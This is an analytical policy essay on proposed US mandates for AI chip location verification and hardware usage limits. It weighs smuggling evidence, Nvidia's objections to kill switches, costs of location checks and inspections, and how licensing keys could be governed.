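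Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025. Representatives including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were trying to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures aimed at China, and Beijing condemned the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

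Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text of the defence bill, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chip tracking was then close to becoming law, but the House and Senate still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

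The committee's March text gave the Commerce Department more time than the original bill, as Rehman points out:

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
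| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them, within two years of the assessment |

Under the March timetable, if the law were signed in December 2026, the basic mechanism would arrive by December 2027, and any stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030. Negotiators may have changed these terms since then.

Exporters could comply through data centre inspections, company attestations, or signals that show roughly where a chip is, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass these checks whether it was used to forecast the weather or train a weapons model.

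The stronger mechanisms could in principle go further. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the bill as introduced in 2025. The bill allowed the assessment to consider features that slow a chip down, but prohibited any feature that disabled a chip without due process. Officials could therefore study a usage limit, but the original bill did not require one.

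Foster, a US lawmaker, wants to require usage limits in AI chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they had the proper export licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, with a check that a chip would have to pass before it could connect, according to Newsroom America.

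### Does the harm pass through chips that a law can reach?

Supporters of controls on chips can point to how many chips already get past export rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. By chip count alone, they would be enough for about 220 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3.

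The estimate is uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they detect. Prosecutors and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes. These set a minimum, and researchers estimate the rest with statistical models. Suppose the known schemes accounted for 100,000 chips. The total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggled chips went undetected, and a million if nine-tenths did.

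The known smuggling routes vary. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace chips through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers) describes a deal that sent more than 8,000 chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In all these cases, a limit inside the chip would have stayed with it through every change of seller or carrier, which is the best argument for putting the control in hardware instead of relying on paperwork.

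Opponents reply that what people can do with AI depends less and less on having the most advanced chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smaller models, which developers may have built without the best chips, are gaining value as people adapt them to specific jobs. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". A US mandate could put a limit in Nvidia's chips, but China also has its own chip designers, such as Huawei, whose designs the mandate could not reach. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors.

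These objections narrow the premise but don't refute it. US companies design most of the AI chips sold outside the United States, according to Tavenner, and Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers for them if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. Harmful large training runs still depend on chips that US law can regulate, but a limit on data-centre chips would do little to stop people from misusing small published models on gaming cards.

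### Would the limit hold against smugglers and governments?

No one has yet demonstrated an AI chip that can keep enforcing a usage limit against a determined government. Opponents of a mandate consider this a nearly decisive objection, because the US export rules are aimed at China, whose government has specialised laboratories and could help companies defeat the limit. The mandate might then burden honest owners everywhere and still fail in China.

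Supporters can answer that a usage limit could reduce smuggling even if it can be broken, because most smuggling is a business. The 8,000 chips that went to Russia were worth $300 million, or about $37,500 each. If unlocking each chip added $20,000, the same number of chips would cost another $160 million, and some buyers would look for an alternative. CSET makes the same argument for location checks, although Feldgoise says that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

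This answer fails if a state laboratory finds and shares one way to defeat the limits on every chip of a given model, because the added cost per chip could then fall to almost nothing. A mandate also wouldn't affect chips that smugglers have already delivered.

The premise is therefore plausible for companies and ordinary smugglers but unproven for states. The evidence for it could improve fairly quickly if manufacturers built a test chip and paid independent teams to attack it. Until then, a legislator who votes for a usage limit is relying on a prediction that the engineering will work.

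### Can owners trust whoever holds the keys?

Even a usage limit that worked perfectly would give someone new power over other people's machines. Nvidia opposed that power on principle in its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its GPUs are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres. Nvidia argued that a built-in way to disable the chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because a single flaw could affect all of them.

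The company compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake. It accepted features such as "find my phone" because they are optional and the user controls them. On this view, a buyer owns the whole machine and has the right to decide whether to run it.

Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency promoted this encryption chip in 1993, with an arrangement that let the government obtain the keys to people's communications. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies then promoted the privacy of their rival products, and US companies lost business.

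Part of Nvidia's argument doesn't apply to the published designs for usage limits. Nvidia objects to secret backdoors and controls that disable a chip without the user's knowledge, but buyers would know about an offline licence from the start, and it needs no hidden command. The comparison with the Clipper chip is also loose. Stolen Clipper keys could have exposed private messages, but someone who stole the signing key for a usage limit could approve forbidden chips without learning what anyone was computing.

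The objection that a licensing office would be a single point of failure is harder to answer. If every licence lasted seven days, an attack that closed the office for eight days would stop every chip in the scheme. Longer licences would make the scheme safer against an outage but slower to act against a thief. With 90-day licences, owners who renewed early would have weeks to spare, but a smuggler could also use a stolen chip for up to 90 days. Exempting medical and safety equipment would help, and it would weaken the scheme little because equipment such as a CT scanner is poorly suited to training a leading model.

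Nvidia's record on owners' rights falls short of its statement. Its mining limiter slowed cards that buyers owned outright, when this suited the company's plans for gamers. But the limiter restricted only one use and could not turn a card off, and Nvidia did not add it to cards it had already sold. Those are reasonable conditions for a government too. Buyers can turn down a chip they know is limited, but a firmware update that adds a limit later takes away something they have already paid for.

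Concentrated power is a more serious objection than ownership. Whoever signs the licences decides who may train AI, and could use that decision to reward allies, punish critics or win a trade dispute. The US government's changes of mind about Nvidia's H20 in 2025 affected only new sales to China. If the H20 had needed a renewable operating licence, the government could have disabled chips that customers had already installed.

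Supporters would divide the keys among several governments, but much would then depend on the voting rule. If five states share control and all must sign each renewal, any one of them can stop everyone's chips. If one signature is enough, any of them can approve its own secret project. Requiring three signatures avoids both problems, although three allies could still shut out the other two.

Courts and appeals could constrain a domestic authority in a way that mathematics cannot. To appeal effectively, an owner would need to know why the authority had refused a renewal and to keep the chips running while a judge considered the case, at least when the danger was not immediate. No published chip design provides these protections by itself. The third premise is at present the weakest of the four because it depends on an institution that legislators would have to create.

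### Lost sales and buyers' trust abroad

China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip shows how quickly suspicion can affect a product. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain the chip's security risks and submit evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator referred to calls by US lawmakers for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. CSIS reports that the regulator also cited US experts' claims that the chips could be used to track users or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors.

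Days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking. Taipei Times (2025) reported this alongside Nvidia's denial. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

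Opponents of a mandate can reasonably say that if a rumour did this much damage, a law would do more. But the episode also weakens their case, because Nvidia lost trust in China without any mandate. Its public promise not to build kill switches did not prevent the warnings. Beijing had another motive, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and CSIS notes that Beijing has used US export controls to justify investment in domestic designers. The huge Chinese orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 in 2026 suggest that many buyers will buy a good chip despite some suspicion.

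The sales that a mandate would put at risk are mostly in Europe, the Middle East and the rest of Asia. Sales in China are also a poor measure of its cost, because the United States already restricts what Nvidia can sell there. CSIS compares the situation to that of the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying, partly because of the control its software gives the United States. It thinks European and Israeli chip makers could present themselves as neutral suppliers.

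This is a real risk, but those buyers cannot yet switch easily, and some might prefer a limited chip to none. Cost was also a reason for doubts about the F-35. The Commerce Department suggested in 2023 that chips with built-in limits could be exempt from some export restrictions, which would open markets that are now closed or slow to reach. Nobody has measured whether the sales gained would exceed those lost. The answer probably depends on what the mechanism can do, since a foreign government may tolerate a chip that reveals its location but refuse one that Washington can allow to expire.

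### What location checks cost and what they miss

Tracking a chip's location is much easier than limiting its use. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called location tracking "potentially infeasible", but according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him of the same task, "yeah, of course we can do this". MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November, according to Newsroom America.

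The two statements may not contradict each other. A company can know how to locate one chip and still doubt that the method will work reliably for every customer worldwide. Foster's evidence is also a recollection of private conversations. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, offers other evidence on his side. It quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that working prototypes already exist on H100 chips. It also objects that trade associations want proof at global scale before a mandate but oppose the deployment that would provide it.

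Nvidia has since begun that deployment itself with Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the export-control agency. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

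Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced no start date and no penalty for a company that declines. The location verification tool relies on signed reports from the chip, which only Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support. Even so, it is hard to call location checks in general untested when one tool covers 100,000 GPUs.

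Nvidia has also changed its account of smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent this, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Huang also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

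That last assurance covers only what Nvidia believed, and its sales records were a poor guide to where chips went. In fiscal 2025 it billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, while less than 2% of revenue came from products it shipped there, according to Caro. The gap had lawful reasons, since many companies centralize invoicing, but it shows why officials want evidence from the chip or the building as well as the invoice.

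CSET compared five ways to provide it: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. It judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification passed. The latter is a form of geolocation in which trusted servers time a chip's reply to a signal.

Feldgoise and his colleagues then simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and conditions. The ping method found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every combination, although this result comes from a model, not a trial with real smugglers. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious reading.

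The cost looks small. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for a firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers. The highest annual figure would buy about 330 chips at the price in the Russian smuggling case. These estimates leave out audits, legal work and the staff who would investigate the results.

Those staff could be the scarcest resource. CSIS points out that many data centres keep chips offline and large cloud companies do not run all their chips at once, so a silent chip has not necessarily been moved. If the scheme covered a million chips and 2% were silent in a given month for innocent reasons, officials would have 20,000 false leads. Transformer describes BIS as extremely short of resources. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Act's supporters reply that owners of offline chips could choose periodic audits instead.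 Rehman warns that owners who know the audit date could move the evidence, so visits would need to be random or at short notice.

Location checks are also limited by their accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to show that a chip probably hasn't moved from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, but not that it is still in the right building. Well-resourced opponents might also be able to fake a chip's location.

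Even a perfect location reading provides little information about how a chip is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Information about use is the main thing a usage limit could add, although most proposed designs would get it from a licence application rather than the chip.

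### How usage limits compare with cheaper measures

Checks on customers address the use of rented chips more directly. CSIS proposes requiring cloud companies to verify their customers as banks do, and to monitor high-risk work. The defence bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote. Nvidia says it is applying the department's existing remote-access rules worldwide.

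Customer checks do not reach a company that runs its own data centre, and a front company can give false answers. Some of the gaps in one measure fall within the reach of another:

| Measure | What officials can learn or prevent | Main gap | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | Can stop a chip that has no permission or has used up its budget | Cannot judge the purpose of the work | A lawful owner's chips stop |
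| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Does not show who is using it | Officials investigate an innocent owner |
| Inspection | Whether a particular chip is present, and perhaps whether anyone has altered it | Sees nothing between visits | A wasted visit |
| Cloud customer check | Who is renting the chips, and for what stated purpose | Misses owners who use their own chips | A lawful customer waits for access |

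Officials also have simpler tools than usage limits. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers require no change to the chip, but they cover only shipments that officials already suspect. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that officials could introduce in about a year, while a hardened usage limit would take several.

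Governments therefore have good reason to try the cheaper measures against smuggling first. These would catch some of the same people sooner, and mistakes would do less harm. But a usage limit has the clear advantage of working without an investigator. A location check may reveal that 2,000 chips have reached China, but the chips will keep working there, and US officials cannot retrieve them.

A regulator enforcing a cap on large training runs would learn nothing new from location checks, because the developers subject to the cap would mostly keep their chips in known buildings under their own names. Customer checks would not help either if the developer owned the chips. The regulator would have to rely on the developer's own reports and on inspections. It could use a meter to check the reports, and under a treaty between rival states, meter readings might be the only evidence both sides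 would accept.

### Whether to require the hardware early

Supporters of a mandate have a good argument against waiting for better evidence. Secure chips take years to design and years more to replace older ones, so a government that waits until it needs a cap on training will not have the means to enforce it. It could instead require the hardware now, leave it switched off, and decide later by law whether to use it.

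A foreign buyer would have to trust every future US government not to activate the dormant control, and an attacker who found a flaw could activate it without a vote. Almost all of Nvidia's objection therefore applies to this proposal.

A meter that could sign a record of a chip's work, but could not slow or stop the chip, would avoid much of this problem. If the meter failed, the records would have a gap, but the data centre would keep running. The meter would still raise questions of privacy and trust, and inspectors or courts would have to act on what it recorded. But it would supply evidence that location checks cannot, and engineers could learn from it how reliably protected hardware survives ordinary use.

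On the present evidence, governments should not require limits that can stop a chip. They have better reasons to require location and customer checks, and to fund prototype meters and independent attempts to break them. Foster's planned bill would go further. Before agreeing to it, legislators could ask to see a working chip that has survived attempts to break its limits. They could also specify in the law who may refuse a renewal, on what grounds, and how long an owner's chips keep running during an appeal.
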